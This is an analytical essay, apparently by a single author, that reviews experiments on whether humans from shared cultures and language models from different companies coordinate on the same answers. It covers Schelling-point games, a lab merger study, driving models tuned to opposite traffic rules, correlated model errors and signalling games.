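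The researchers paired the models with recorded choices from university students. GPT-oss-120B played much like someone following the nearest-square rule and earned 28.5 points on average, while its human partners earned 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned almost the same, but its partners earned only 18.8. More reasoning made little difference in this game too. The larger model did well even though the players' interests partly conflicted, which usually makes matching harder. This suggests that it can find an answer that depends on distance more easily than one that depends on what people in a particular town like.

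### Five companies and 75 open questions

The hunch that models should be good at these questions because they learned from much of the same data comes from *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author tested one reasoning model from each of five companies: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. These models were stronger than those in Aharon and colleagues' main results, and every match paired models from different companies, so self-play could not inflate the scores.

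The author gave the models 75 short prompts, from "A number between 1 and 10" to "A surprising word". The author told the models that other AI models would see the same prompt and that each model would earn a point for every other model whose answer was identical. A model could earn up to 4 points per prompt, or 300 in all. The author ignored differences in capitals and punctuation.

GPT-5 came first with 138 points, an average of 1.84 per prompt. Claude and Grok had 128 each, DeepSeek-R1 had 127 and Gemini had 123. Together they scored 644 of a possible 1,500 points, so two of these models matched about 43% of the time. The prompts had no list of options, and blind guessing would almost never have produced a match on most of them. All five models answered 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. Four named Springfield as a minor town in the USA,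 and four gave Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an unusual phrase.

The author had still expected better, including full agreement on "an island", "a moon" and "an AI model". There was no human group to compare with. One commenter thought they would have done much worse than any of the models, and the author agreed that the models were probably better at this than a person answering quickly. That is plausible, but the author came up with the prompts without much care, and the 43% would change with a different set.

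Some of the mismatches look like effects of post-training. Asked for the worst country, four models answered North Korea and Claude answered "None". Many people online have opinions about the worst country, so Claude's answer more likely comes from how its company trained it to behave than from its pretraining text. Asked for an AI model, Grok answered "Grok", which may have come up first because its company taught it to use that name for itself. If models from different companies each named themselves, their answers would not match.

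*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found a similar mix of similarities and differences in a larger study, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. The models' coordination rates were fairly close, ranging from 0.62 to 0.85. Their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size did. Affonso suggests that pretraining produced the similarities and that the developers' own training produced the differences.

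The similar coordination rates are weaker evidence for the argument from shared text than they may appear. Two models can each coordinate with their partners 70% of the time and still do badly with each other. The games also used abstract option labels in random arrangements. Models played several rounds and could see earlier moves, so they could learn from a partner's moves instead of relying on text they had both read. Some partners were simple programs with fixed strategies.

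One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that its scores reflected a shared bias and that the models were not reasoning about each other at all. On this view, the models repeat common patterns from their training data, which would look the same as coordination in an experiment where every model is trying to match. The author replied that the models clearly understood the game, and quoted Claude's written reasoning on "An island". Claude had described the task as a coordination game and looked for a "Schelling point answer", although the instructions never mentioned Schelling.

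The reasoning is evidence against the claim that the models were not considering one another, but it doesn't show that doing so changed their answers or helped them match. "An island" was one of the prompts on which the author had expected full agreement and did not get it. The models in Aharon and colleagues' study also mentioned the partner in their reasons, then took the first item from a shuffled list. Hayler and colleagues likewise attribute more advanced models' failures in signalling games to poor reasoning about the partner.

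"Pond" is better evidence for the author's side. It is a slightly odd answer to "a minor lake", since a pond is arguably not a lake, and it seems unlikely that five models would all give it unless they were trying to match one another. But it might be what these models answer whenever they are limited to a word or two. The author acknowledged that the experiment needed a baseline, in which the models would give a very short answer to each prompt without being told about scores or partners. If all five still answered "pond", that would support the commenter's view.

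## Coordination failures between human groups

Abitbol's international group matched less often than Schelling's respondents had, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to show how much of the difference came from culture. Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, made a cleaner comparison by giving the same game online to over 1,000 people, most of whom lived in India or the United States.

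The two players in a pair had to choose the same way of dividing a reward. Two of the divisions gave one player far more than the other, while a third treated both equally but paid slightly less in total. For example, the payoffs could be 9 and 1, 1 and 9, or 4.5 each. Players in India chose the unequal divisions significantly more often than players in the United States.

Either choice is reasonable if the partner will make the same one. Problems arise when the partner comes from a place with a different habit. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Jackson is an external professor, the results suggest that people play better with partners from their own culture and are poor at predicting what people from other cultures will do. Jackson gives a more familiar example in *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014). A bureaucrat who asks for a bribe might lose the job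 in one country, while people in another would consider the request normal.

This supports the first premise of the argument from shared text more directly than Abitbol's results do. But the players' interests partly conflicted, because each wanted the larger share, and the two populations may have differed in how much they minded inequality as well as in what they expected of a partner. Two language models with the same goal would not have this conflict of interest.

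People in different countries can respond to the same fact about a partner in opposite ways. Adriani, Pompeo and Sonderegger (2021), in *Gender effects in the battle of the sexes*, found that players in India were more "hawkish", or readier to hold out for the better outcome for themselves, when they faced a woman, while players in Norway were more hawkish when they faced a man. The effect appeared only among less educated Indians and highly educated Norwegian men. Two players could in principle use each other's gender to decide who should give way, but only if both draw the same conclusion from it.

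### How much mixing two groups should cost

If two groups have different habits, it seems natural to expect mixed pairs to do worse than pairs from either group. That doesn't follow. Let $p_j$ be the share of the first group who choose option $j$, and $q_j$ the share of the second group who choose it. Suppose that people choose in the same way whoever their partner is. Two members of the first group then match with probability $\sum_j p_j^2$, two members of the second with probability $\sum_j q_j^2$, and one from each with probability $\sum_j p_j q_j$. Subtracting the mixed rate from the average of the other two gives

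$$\text{loss from mixing} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (p_j - q_j)^2$$

Because the differences between groups are squared, moderate ones lower the match rate only modestly. Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of the other choose an equal division, and the rest of each group split evenly between the same two unequal divisions. Pairs from the first group match 53.5% of the time, pairs from the second 34%, and mixed pairs 37%. The mixed rate is below the average of the two groups but above the second group's own rate. Matching falls from 100% within each group to zero in mixed pairs only when each group is unanimous and the two groups choose different answers.

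In *Collectivism-individualism*, Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman (2020) gave 93 students in Israel and 95 in China a set of boards, each showing circles and two squares. Students assigned every circle to one of the squares and scored a point if an unseen partner made all the same assignments. On the ten boards given to everyone, two Israeli students matched 52.07% of the time on average, and two Chinese students matched 52.04% of the time.

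The averages don't show the differences between boards. The Chinese students did better on seven of the ten, but on a completely symmetrical board the Israelis matched 74% of the time and the Chinese students only 49%, about what guessing would give. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that Israelis tend to see items on the right as focal points. They report that nine of the ten differences are statistically significant, but that may overstate the certainty, since each student's score depended on the choices of the same classmates.

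The researchers only paired students from the same university, so the experiment does not show how a mixed pair would do, but the results for the symmetrical board allow an estimate. If there were two possible answers, a match rate of 74% means that about 85% of the Israelis gave the same one. The Chinese students were evenly divided, so they would match anyone about half the time. A mixed pair would therefore have done worse than two Israelis and no worse than two Chinese students.

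Students also differed within each country, so nationality is only a rough guide to which of them share a rule. In both countries, some mainly assigned circles to the nearer square, while others mainly tried to give each square the same number. On boards where the two rules give different answers, a Chinese student who goes by distance would match an Israeli student who does the same, but not a classmate who evens out the numbers.

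### A loss that may look like an insult

Brooks, Hoff and Pandey (2018), in *Cultural impediments to learning to cooperate*, compared high-caste and low-caste men who spoke the same language and lived in the same ten villages in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. They recruited 122 men, according to their shorter account, Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor*.

The men played a stag hunt, a game named after Rousseau's story of hunters who catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, although any of them could catch a hare alone. In each round, a player put either six tokens or two into a joint project. If both players put in six, each gained four. A player who put in six while his partner put in two lost three. A player who put in two gained one, whatever his partner did.

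Both players do best when both put in six, so their interests don't conflict. But putting in six is risky. If $p$ is the chance that the partner also does so, it gains $4p - 3(1-p)$ tokens on average, which beats the certain gain of one token from the smaller contribution only if $p$ is above 4/7, or about 57%. In the first round, 68% of low-caste men and 53% of high-caste men put in six. A man who correctly predicted those figures would have put in six with a low-caste partner and the smaller amount with a high-caste one.

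Each man played five rounds with an anonymous partner of his own caste status and five with a partner of the other status. By the last round of a pairing, both men put in six in 73% of low-caste pairs, 50% of mixed pairs and 32% of high-caste pairs. This counts against the idea that a shared culture protects people from miscoordination, because the high-caste men did worst when paired with one another.

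In pairs of every kind, roughly 90% of players put in six again after a success. But when a player had put in six and lost tokens because his partner had not, 71% of low-caste men tried again in the next round, compared with 42% of high-caste men. Brooks and colleagues think that many high-caste men took the loss as an insult and retaliated by putting in two, the only form of retaliation the game allowed. Low-caste men may have been more inclined to see the loss as a misunderstanding.

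The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove this interpretation, but they found that wealth and education did not explain the difference. They also ran a separate survey about harms with ambiguous motives, such as a neighbour letting cattle graze on someone's field. When they asked men what they would have done, 37% of high-caste respondents and 17% of low-caste respondents described something aggressive. These answers make the interpretation plausible, but a hypothetical dispute with a neighbour differs from losing three tokens to a stranger.

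The Brookings account also describes a drawing that people can see as either a bird or a rabbit. Most visitors to a zoo in Zurich saw a bird in October, but on Easter Sunday most saw a rabbit. The city's culture presumably changed little between those dates. What people have on their minds affects what they notice, so people who share a culture can still interpret the same thing differently.

### Two pairs become one firm

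High and low castes have lived apart for many generations, but two groups can develop separate habits in much less time, as Weber and Camerer (2003) showed in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*. They wanted to know why so many company mergers fail. The merger of Daimler-Benz and Chrysler, for instance, combined a formal German management style with a much more relaxed American one. The effect of such differences is hard to measure in real mergers, because employees who stayed through a successful merger may remember the two firms as more alike than they were. Weber and Camerer therefore set up tiny firms in a laboratory.

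The participants were students at the California Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. Each firm had a manager and an employee, who looked at the same 16 pictures of people in offices. In every round, the experimenter showed the manager eight of the pictures in a certain order, and the manager described them so that the employee could pick them out in that order. Each player earned a dollar minus about a third of a cent for every second they took. The manager and employee swapped roles after each round and played 20 rounds.

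The pairs' descriptions of the pictures started out long. One pair described a picture by its two men and one woman, the ties, the woman's short blond hair, the graphs on the computers and the man pointing at a chart. After several rounds they just called it "PowerPoint". Psychologists had already studied how a single pair shortens its descriptions. Other pairs ended up with different names for the same picture, including "Guy hunching" and "Woman sitting, smiling". Another pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor who taught them both.

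After the 20th round, the researchers merged two firms and randomly chose which one took over. A member of that firm became the permanent manager and described the pictures to two employees at once, the old partner and one person from the other firm. The fourth player dropped out. The merged firm played ten more rounds. These are the average times across the 11 sessions:

| Stage | Seconds to finish |
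|---|---|
| First round of the experiment | 249 |
| Tenth round | 95 |
| Last five rounds before the merger | 52 |
| Last round before the merger | 48 |
| First round after the merger | 130 |
| First five rounds after the merger | 111 |
| Next five rounds after the merger | 61 |

Practice had cut the time by 201 seconds before the merger, and the merger added back 82 seconds, about two-fifths of that gain. Times rose in all 11 sessions. The merged firms then improved quickly, but their average time did not return to 52 seconds in any of their ten rounds.

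The old employee slowed down too. In the first round after the merger, the new employee took 146 seconds on average and the old one took 114. When a manager said "Uday Rao", the old employee knew which picture to choose but had to wait while the manager found another way to describe it to the new employee, who had never heard of the professor. By the fourth round, both employees took about 80 seconds.

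### Whether the names caused the delay

Neither the size of the group nor the end of the role swapping seems to explain the slowdown. A manager might need more time to direct two people than one, but when Weber and Camerer ran five further sessions in which groups of three worked together from the start, these groups were as fast as the pairs. In other sessions, the same person was manager throughout, and the results did not change.

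These checks do not rule out that people need a few rounds to get used to a stranger's voice and pace, even if they all use the same names, because the groups of three never had to adjust to a new member halfway through. A sharper test would be to teach two pairs the same names before merging them. If those pairs hardly slowed down, the difference in names would be the cause of the original delay. I expect most of the delay would disappear, given how often the participants stumbled over particular names, but the experiment does not establish this.

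The first lesson, that groups that share a broad culture can quickly develop incompatible local conventions, holds up fairly well, though "incompatible" is a bit strong. In one session, the manager's old firm had called a picture "coffee mugs" and the new employee's "cupboard in back". The picture contained both, so either name was accurate and the employee could learn the manager's. Drivers, by contrast, can't keep to the left and the right at once. The merged firms recovered most of their speed because their members could keep talking and learn more names.

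Their shared culture still helped. Everyone spoke English, and most presumably knew what PowerPoint was. Even in the first round after the merger, new employees needed much less time than pairs had needed at the beginning, although some of that advantage came from knowing the pictures. Two strangers without a common language would surely have done worse. This fits the modest version of the first premise, that people with a common culture miscoordinate less than people without one. It also shows how much people with a common culture can still miscoordinate.

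Weber and Camerer use a definition from the economist Jacques Cremer that helps explain this. He defines company culture as the knowledge that employees share but people outside the firm mostly lack. Knowledge of English or office furniture doesn't count, but knowing that "Uday Rao" means a certain picture does. If pretraining gives language models something like the students' common background, then post-training by separate companies may be more like the 20 rounds in separate pairs. Two models could share nearly all their knowledge but not the small part that a particular task depends on.

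### What the participants expected

Before the merger, the researchers asked all four players to predict the merged firm's average time over its ten rounds. The players could see the complete record of both pairs' times but didn't yet know who would be in the merged firm. The player left out would receive $10 for a prediction within three seconds of the true average and $4 for one within 20 seconds.

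The players predicted an average of 69 seconds after the merger, but the actual average was 86. Of the 43 predictions that Weber and Camerer analysed, 33 were too optimistic. Compared with the 52 seconds of the last rounds before the merger, the players expected a slowdown of 17 seconds, about half the actual 34.

Overestimating how much the two pairs had in common may not explain the whole error. A player could have foreseen that the names would differ but expected the new employee to learn them faster. An average over ten rounds does not separate these mistakes. People also tend to underestimate how long tasks take. Weber and Camerer reply that this tendency disappears when people base their estimates on past experience, and these players had plenty of it. That reply is only partly convincing, because the players had worked with one familiar partner and were forecasting something they had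 never done.

The records may even have encouraged their optimism. A pair that takes 48 seconds has a very efficient set of names, but its speed does not show whether another pair uses the same ones. Weber and Camerer suggest that a more efficient firm may be harder to merge because its private language is more deeply ingrained. Similarly, a language model that coordinates well with its own copies may not coordinate well with other models.

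Other experiments give weaker evidence on whether people underestimate cultural differences. The Santa Fe Institute's summary of Jackson and Xing's study describes poor predictions across cultures, but people can predict poorly by overestimating differences as well as by underestimating them. In *Ambiguity when playing coordination games across cultures*, students at the University of Exeter played a stag hunt and a bargaining game with a partner from their own culture or another one. The researchers expected people to play more safely with a foreign partner, whose behavior they would be less sure of. Among the East Asian students, the partner's culture did not significantly affect play. These students may have underestimated the cultural difference, or they may have lived in Exeter long enough to know what British students do.

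### Whom they blamed

At the end, players rated one another's ability on a nine-point scale. Employees who had moved to the new firm had given their old partner an average of 6.7 but gave the new manager 4.8. Employees who had stayed with their manager gave that manager 7.3 and the newcomer 6.2. Managers also rated the newcomer lower than their old partner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

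When asked how difficult each person's task was, the people who had stayed together said that the newcomer had the harder job, but they still rated the newcomer as less able. Weber and Camerer see this as a case of the common tendency to blame people for what their circumstances cause. The newcomers were slower at first, so some of the low ratings may have reflected what the players had just watched. The low ratings for new managers are harder to explain that way, since a manager who had been quick with one partner was now struggling to explain the same pictures to another.

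The "coffee mugs" session shows how such blame can begin. The manager and new employee spent almost a minute on that picture. The employee had found the right one and tried to confirm it by asking whether there was a cupboard at the back. The manager answered, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!", although the cupboard was there. The question was sensible, and the manager's impatience made the delay longer. As with the men in Uttar Pradesh, a small mismatch became a bigger problem because of how people reacted to it.

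### How far the lessons carry

In this experiment, every second spent explaining a picture cost the players money, so even a successful clarification counted as a loss. Without time pressure, players might have been just as confused at first but still ended up with the same pictures. The experiment therefore measures how much money players lost while working out each other's names for the pictures, and it probably overstates the problem for work in which accuracy matters more than speed. It may understate the danger for agents that must act once and at the same moment, because they would have no chance to ask what a name meant.

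It also matters that one manager, always from the acquiring firm, stayed in charge for all ten rounds, so the newcomer never got to choose the names. The two employees had different vocabularies but listened to the same instructions, so a long explanation for one delayed the other. If the roles had rotated, the group might have adopted the better names from each firm, or it might have taken even longer to settle on names. Separate conversations would have spared the old employee most of the waiting.

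Whether the slowdown made the merger a failure depends on the measure used. A reviewer pointed out that the merged firm needed three workers instead of four, which would save a quarter of the wages. Counting that saving, it matched the old firms if it finished within about 69 seconds, which it did from the sixth round. Over 50 rounds instead of ten, the merger would probably have looked worthwhile despite its difficult start.

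A couple of participants asked for a few minutes to talk before the merged firm began. A consultant told Weber and Camerer that he gives merging companies a new task to work on together, so that neither side can fall back on its old methods. Weber and Camerer proposed testing such remedies in later experiments.

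## Models tuned to the driving rules of two countries

Weber and Camerer's students shared a language and a culture, but over 20 rounds, separate pairs developed different names for the same pictures. Hammond and colleagues ran a roughly comparable test on language models. They took copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had the same pretraining, and trained each copy further on the traffic rules of one country.

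Under the two countries' rules, American drivers move to the right when an emergency vehicle comes up from behind, and Indian drivers move to the left. The researchers had a stronger model, GPT-4, write questions and answers about each country's rules, and they checked them by hand. They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which continues a model's training on examples the customer supplies, to produce an American version and an Indian version.

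Each simulation was set on a two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. GPT-4 Vision, a model that can process images, described the scene in words. The two driving models each read the description and chose a single move, such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed", without any earlier contact with each other. Hammond and colleagues counted a failure whenever conflicting moves blocked the ambulance.

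Untuned copies of GPT-3.5 failed in 2 of 40 simulations, or 5%. The American and Indian versions failed in 31 of 40, or 77.5%, often because they chose opposite sides. With so few runs, the true rates could be anywhere from about 1% to 17% for the untuned models and from about 62% to 89% for the tuned ones, but chance can't explain the gap.

### What the tuning changed

The 5% fits the argument from shared text, but it comes from self-play. The untuned drivers were the same model reading the same description, so almost any consistent habit would have let them avoid each other, including one from OpenAI's post-training. Pairing models from two different companies would have been a harder test of the argument.

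The 77.5% shows that a little tuning can undo this agreement. Tuning on questions and answers about traffic presumably left most of what GPT-3.5 had learned intact. Both versions probably retained the fact that Indians drive on the left and Americans on the right, since such facts are common on the web. The tuning changed which rule each version followed by default.

People drive on whichever side the local rule requires, so an Indian driver who rents a car in Texas moves over to the right. Each tuned model instead followed the rule it had been tuned on. Telling both models which country they were in might have prevented many of the failures, unless the tuning had made them ignore such information.

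The experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary post-training causes failures like these. The researchers trained the models directly on two rules they knew were incompatible, whereas companies mostly create differences between their models by accident. GPT-3.5 is also very old by now, and a stronger model might allow for the other driver following a different rule, but that alone wouldn't determine which side to choose. Hammond and colleagues add that real driving involves complex sensors and continuous control. A human driver can see another car begin to drift left and respond, whereas each of these models chose only one move.

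It would also have helped to pair two copies of the American version, and two of the Indian one. If those pairs had often failed too, the tuning might have made the models worse drivers in general. That seems unlikely to explain most of the failures, given how often the two versions picked opposite sides.

### How often different companies' models have the same idea

Models from different companies don't start from the same pretraining, so researchers have to measure how similar they are. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a motto or a description of some iPhone cases. They compared the answers using software that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to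 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Some of this similarity is to be expected, because any two sensible answers to the same request will have a good deal in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. The typical pair still scored 0.70 to 0.72. Two models can therefore score in that range while making different choices, which would be a failure in a coordination game. Part of the effect did survive the stricter comparison, since the answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did.

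Counting ideas is more useful for coordination. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of all answers and in 85.1% of the 617 that offered only one metaphor. Two of those single-metaphor answers drawn at random would therefore both use the river about 72% of the time. Nobody had asked the models to match, so the task resembles the "pick" instruction in the matching experiments.

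Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, though. Across all 12, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers the labelling model could classify, so two such answers would share it perhaps a quarter of the time. People have also favoured the river as a metaphor for time since Heraclitus, and nobody knows whether their answers would match more or less often than the models' did. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but they suspected that most submissions came from language models.

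The wording of the request also mattered. One rewording told the model to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then take a different approach. The most effective rewordings cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. These figures therefore probably overstate how often agents would have the same idea if their companies gave them different instructions.

### Agreement on wrong answers

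Two models that both answer a question correctly will agree whatever their training had in common, so agreement on wrong answers is better evidence of shared tendencies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for models having the same developer.

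Other tests support this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research on other questions usually found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

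Many people also choose tempting wrong answers, so a comparison with random choice exaggerates how unusual the models are. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models, some of them very recent. To account for this problem, they adjusted for how often each model erred and how strongly each question drew other models to the same mistake. Wrong answers still coincided more often than chance would predict.

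Tieman and Markou also asked whether models that give similar answers to open-ended requests make the same mistakes on other tasks. Similarity of meaning barely predicted this. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on errors was 0.141 for the pairs with the most similar answers and 0.139 for those with the least similar. A second measure, which used a file-compression program to find exact patterns of characters shared by two models' answers, was a better predictor. Agreement on errors was 0.167 for the pairs with the most shared patterns and 0.086 for those with the fewest.

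A common mistake also differs from a common convention. If many web pages repeat the same error about Colombian law, models trained on them may all learn it. But the same pages can accurately describe both driving on the left and driving on the right, and when a model has learned both rules, something else has to determine which one it follows. Shared errors are therefore considerable evidence that models learned much the same things, but weaker evidence that they will coordinate.

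### Common text, copied answers or similar post-training

Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how much training text their models have in common. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that even Meta and DeepSeek, which present themselves as open, do not reveal their training data. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

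The case for a large overlap is mostly indirect. Developers want as much text as they can get, and the web is an obvious source. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, that about half of the text on the internet is in English. A Chinese company that collects web text on a large scale is therefore likely to end up with much of the same English writing as an American one.

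Their own experiment fits this explanation. They gave two questionnaires about moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. One questionnaire asked, for example, how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, even though the Chinese government requires models to embed socialist values. On one questionnaire, the developer's country made no detectable difference. On the other, the tilt towards American answers was only about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models. Writing the prompts in Chinese, or telling the models that they were Chinese, reduced the tilt only slightly.

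Some of the similarity may have other causes. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the output of GPT models, and Jiang and colleagues also list text written by AI systems as a possible cause of the resemblances they found. A model that learned from another model's answers is more like a pupil copying a teacher than like someone who grew up in the same town. It could become very good at matching that model without getting any better at matching others.

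Post-training can also make models more alike. Haslett and colleagues traced much of the models' tilt toward American answers on one questionnaire to items about caring for others and avoiding harm, which Americans rated much higher than Chinese people did. Companies commonly train their models to be harmless, so they may have independently pushed their models' answers in the same direction.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports differences that follow national lines. For instance, American models treated unpaid internships as unequal treatment, while Chinese models were more accepting of the hierarchy involved. But the comparison included only statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, so it doesn't measure how common such disagreements are. The researchers also prompted each group in its "native" language, which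 may account for some of the difference. Chinese models could easily resemble Americans on most questions and still disagree with American models about internships.

Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised two models' agreement on errors by only about 2 percentage points in one collection and 7 in the other. Affonso found large differences in cooperation between models from different developers. Together, these results suggest that post-training influences how a model treats a partner more than which facts and mistakes it learns. But the two studies measured different things in different models, so this is only a guess.

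Post-training can also affect coordination without introducing a new preference. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's answers to the same task were less varied than its training data, especially after training on human feedback. If post-training raises two models' probabilities of choosing option A from 0.6 to 0.95, their match rate rises from 52% to 90.5%. But if the probabilities start at 0.6 and 0.4 and move to 0.95 and 0.05, the match rate falls from 48% to 9.5%, because making each model more consistent has widened a small existing difference between them.

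### Agents given the same bedtime story

Developers can also give their agents something in common through the prompt. *The Power of Stories*, by Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues, tested whether a shared story would make language models work together better, as national myths and folktales are supposed to do for people. The agents were all copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and each was told in its prompt that its behaviour was influenced by a bedtime story its mother had read to it every night.

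Eight of the stories were about teamwork, including a folktale about pulling up a giant turnip. For comparison, other agents received a nonsense story, no story, or an instruction to maximise their own reward. In the basic version, groups of four played five rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received tokens and chose how many to put in a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four.

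Private and common interests conflict in this game, so it is not a pure coordination game. Suppose each of the four agents has 10 tokens. If all of them contribute everything, each ends the round with 15. If one keeps its tokens while the others contribute, it ends with 21.25 and the others with 11.25 each. An agent can know exactly what the others will do and still gain by keeping its tokens.

When all four agents had the same teamwork story, they generally contributed more than the comparison groups, and with the best stories they contributed nearly everything. The pattern held in groups of 16 and 32. When each agent in a group received a different prompt, the agents with the selfish instruction earned the most and some of those with teamwork stories earned the least.

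The results don't establish that agents need a common story to cooperate, because the mixed groups differed in more than that. The researchers drew their prompts at random from all twelve, including the four without a teamwork theme. If every prompt was equally likely, about 86% of the mixed groups contained at least one agent without a teamwork story, and a third contained the agent with the selfish instruction. Whoever contributes least in a group also always earns most, since everyone gets an equal share of the pool. The selfish agents' high earnings are therefore weak evidence on whether different stories confused the agents.

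The story prompt also did not tell an agent what the others had read. A group with the same teamwork story may have contributed more only because each member had received a strong hint to be generous. Großmann and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the vocabulary of the stories still encouraged cooperation after they removed the narrative, although the effect seemed weaker. They do not interpret their results as evidence of human-like priming. A better test of common culture would compare four agents with the same teamwork story to four agents with different teamwork stories, in a game where nobody could gain by holding back.

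## Models that disagree about which signal is natural

In the public goods game that Großmann and colleagues used, an agent could gain by keeping its tokens. Hayler and colleagues removed that incentive by using games in which both players always receive the same payoff, so a bad result means the players misunderstood each other or the game.

The researchers tested two kinds of agent. A text agent reads a description of the game and chooses a move when its turn comes. A code agent writes a program in advance for both roles, so that one model's program can play the first role and another model's the second. The researchers told the agents that their strategies would face independently produced partners and asked for strategies that would do well with such partners. In the prompt for code agents, they also warned that incompatible conventions often cause failures.

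### When a signal is worth the risk

In Cat and Dog, the game that Hayler and colleagues studied most closely, a wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, chosen at random. She can end the game at once for a payoff of 1, or lose 5 to remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal. She can also signal to him, at no loss, with a light bulb on his side that she turns on or leaves off. Bob then guesses the animal or declines to guess. A correct guess gains 10, a wrong one loses 10, and declining gains 0.5.

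Removing the wall guarantees a total of 5, since Bob can see the answer. The light can earn the full 10, but nothing in the rules determines whether a lit bulb means a cat or a dog. Let $s$ be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends, and suppose that he always guesses. The expected payoff from signalling is

$$10s - 10(1-s) = 20s - 10$$

This is more than the safe 5 only when $s$ is above 0.75. If 70% of possible partners take a lit bulb to mean a cat, Alice can expect only 4 from using that convention, so she should remove the wall. If she knows nothing about her partner, $s$ is 0.5 and the signal is worth nothing on average.

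Bob faces a lower threshold. Once Alice has left the wall standing, his only alternative to guessing is worth 0.5, so he should guess if $s$ is above 0.525. Acting on a weak hunch may therefore be sensible for Bob, even though Alice was wrong to make him rely on one.

Given the 0.75 threshold, shared training text would help the models here only if it made their readings of the light agree more than three-quarters of the time, and the model playing Alice had good reason to believe that it did. A slight tilt towards the same reading would not be enough.

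### Two opposite conventions, both "natural"

Text agents from different companies scored well below 5 when paired. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then decided that a lit bulb should mean a cat, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a lit bulb would naturally mean a dog, because the light was an active warning, and did not consider declining to guess.

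Both rationales have some basis in human habits. People tend to pair the first thing with the first thing, and warning lights come on when there is a problem. But a model can find a good reason for either convention and then treat that reason as evidence that its partner will find the same one. The students in Weber and Camerer's experiment also overestimated how smoothly they would work with new partners, but they at least expected some delay.

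Hayler and colleagues then gave each text agent the same situation 100 times to see how consistently it behaved. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases and otherwise turned on the light. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw. Bob can't learn anything from a signal that never changes, so he can only be right half the time. When Grok 4.1 Fast played with a copy of itself, it averaged −0.75 and ended with zero or less in 53% of games.

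One possible explanation is that a text agent playing Alice sees only one animal and thinks of a reason why a lit bulb means that animal, whether it is a cat or a dog. A signal only works if Alice would have acted differently had she seen the other animal, and a model that decides one case at a time can easily overlook this.

The researchers also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. This should have helped any model with a settled idea of what the light means, because signalling to a copy would then earn 10. GPT-5.2 did move towards signalling, and its use of the safe option fell from about 75% to about 5%, but it now turned on the light for both animals. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had removed the wall more than 95% of the time when they saw a dog, but did so only around half the time after being told their partner was a copy.

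These results are hard to reconcile with the argument from shared text. The copies learned from exactly the same text and had the same post-training, so differences in training cannot explain why they failed to understand each other. The models seem to have relied on their common background in place of a convention.

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each playing with its own copy, had high failure rates in seven of nine tasks, including Cat and Dog. That count is a little rough because Hayler and colleagues wanted rates near zero, so "high" ranges from 4% for Grok in one repeated signalling game to its 53% in Cat and Dog. In one of the two tasks that the models passed, a pair counted as failing only if the two copies never chose the same lever as each other in ten rounds.

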